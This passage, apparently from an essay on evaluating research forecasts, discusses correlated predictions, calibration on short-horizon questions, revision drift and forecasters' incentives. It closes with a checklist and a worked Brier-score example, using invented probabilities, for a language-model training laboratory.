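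Someone can also make many predictions that all depend on one event. If a forecaster in 2011 had given 90% to each of 20 uses of neural networks, and all 20 had worked, the score would have been an excellent 0.01. If neural networks had disappointed, all 20 would probably have failed together, and the score would have been 0.81. In either case, the 20 predictions would provide roughly one piece of evidence about the forecaster's judgement. Several of Brooks's predictions similarly depend on whether a Waymo car counts as driverless.

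Forecasts about early research may take decades to resolve, and the forecaster may have retired by then. Jotto999 argues that forecasters can at least show that their probabilities are reliable on questions that resolve within three years. Someone who fails that test has given little reason to trust their longer forecasts, though passing it doesn't prove that they can forecast 30 years ahead.

Revisions provide another early check. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't keep moving in the same direction. This was the sound part of Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus. The check works best on the probability of an event by a fixed date, because an expected date naturally moves a little later with each year that the event doesn't happen.

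The hardest problem is that many forecasters stand to gain from their forecasts. A laboratory that is raising money has a strong reason to announce an early date, and missing the deadline several years later may do it little harm. Critics have incentives too. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that strong opinions with no room for doubt are the surest way to build a following. The Brier score encourages honesty only in people who care more about their score than about the money or the audience. A funder could ask a laboratory's researchers for their probabilities in confidence, separately from its official target, and compare them with those of outsiders who have no stake in the laboratory.

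### How to record a forecast about early research

1. Name the research line, the end point and the date. Say which evidence will settle the question, and choose someone else to judge it.
2. Give a probability for each of several dates, and include earlier steps that the line would have to pass on the way to a product.
3. Write down the base rate and, if possible, another person's forecast made on the same day, so that there is something to beat.
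4. Forecast every line on a list that somebody else drew up, including the dull ones, and mark the lines that depend on the same event.
5. Store the forecast where you can't edit it, such as a public forecasting site. Add dated revisions but keep the original.
6. Score everything when it falls due, and count each group of dependent lines once.

For the laboratory that hopes to train language models on a hundredth of the usual text, a record might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

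| Event | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside group reproduces the result on a model 100 times larger | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| One outside organisation pays for a product that depends on the method | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Ten outside organisations pay for such a product | 1% | 6% | 15% |

If the tenth customer signs up in 2033, the forecasts in the bottom row score an average of 0.24 across the three dates. A forecaster who used base rates of 1%, 3% and 6% would score 0.29. The difference is far too small for one laboratory's record to establish skill, so the funder would need similar records for at least several dozen lines of research that don't all depend on the same breakthrough.
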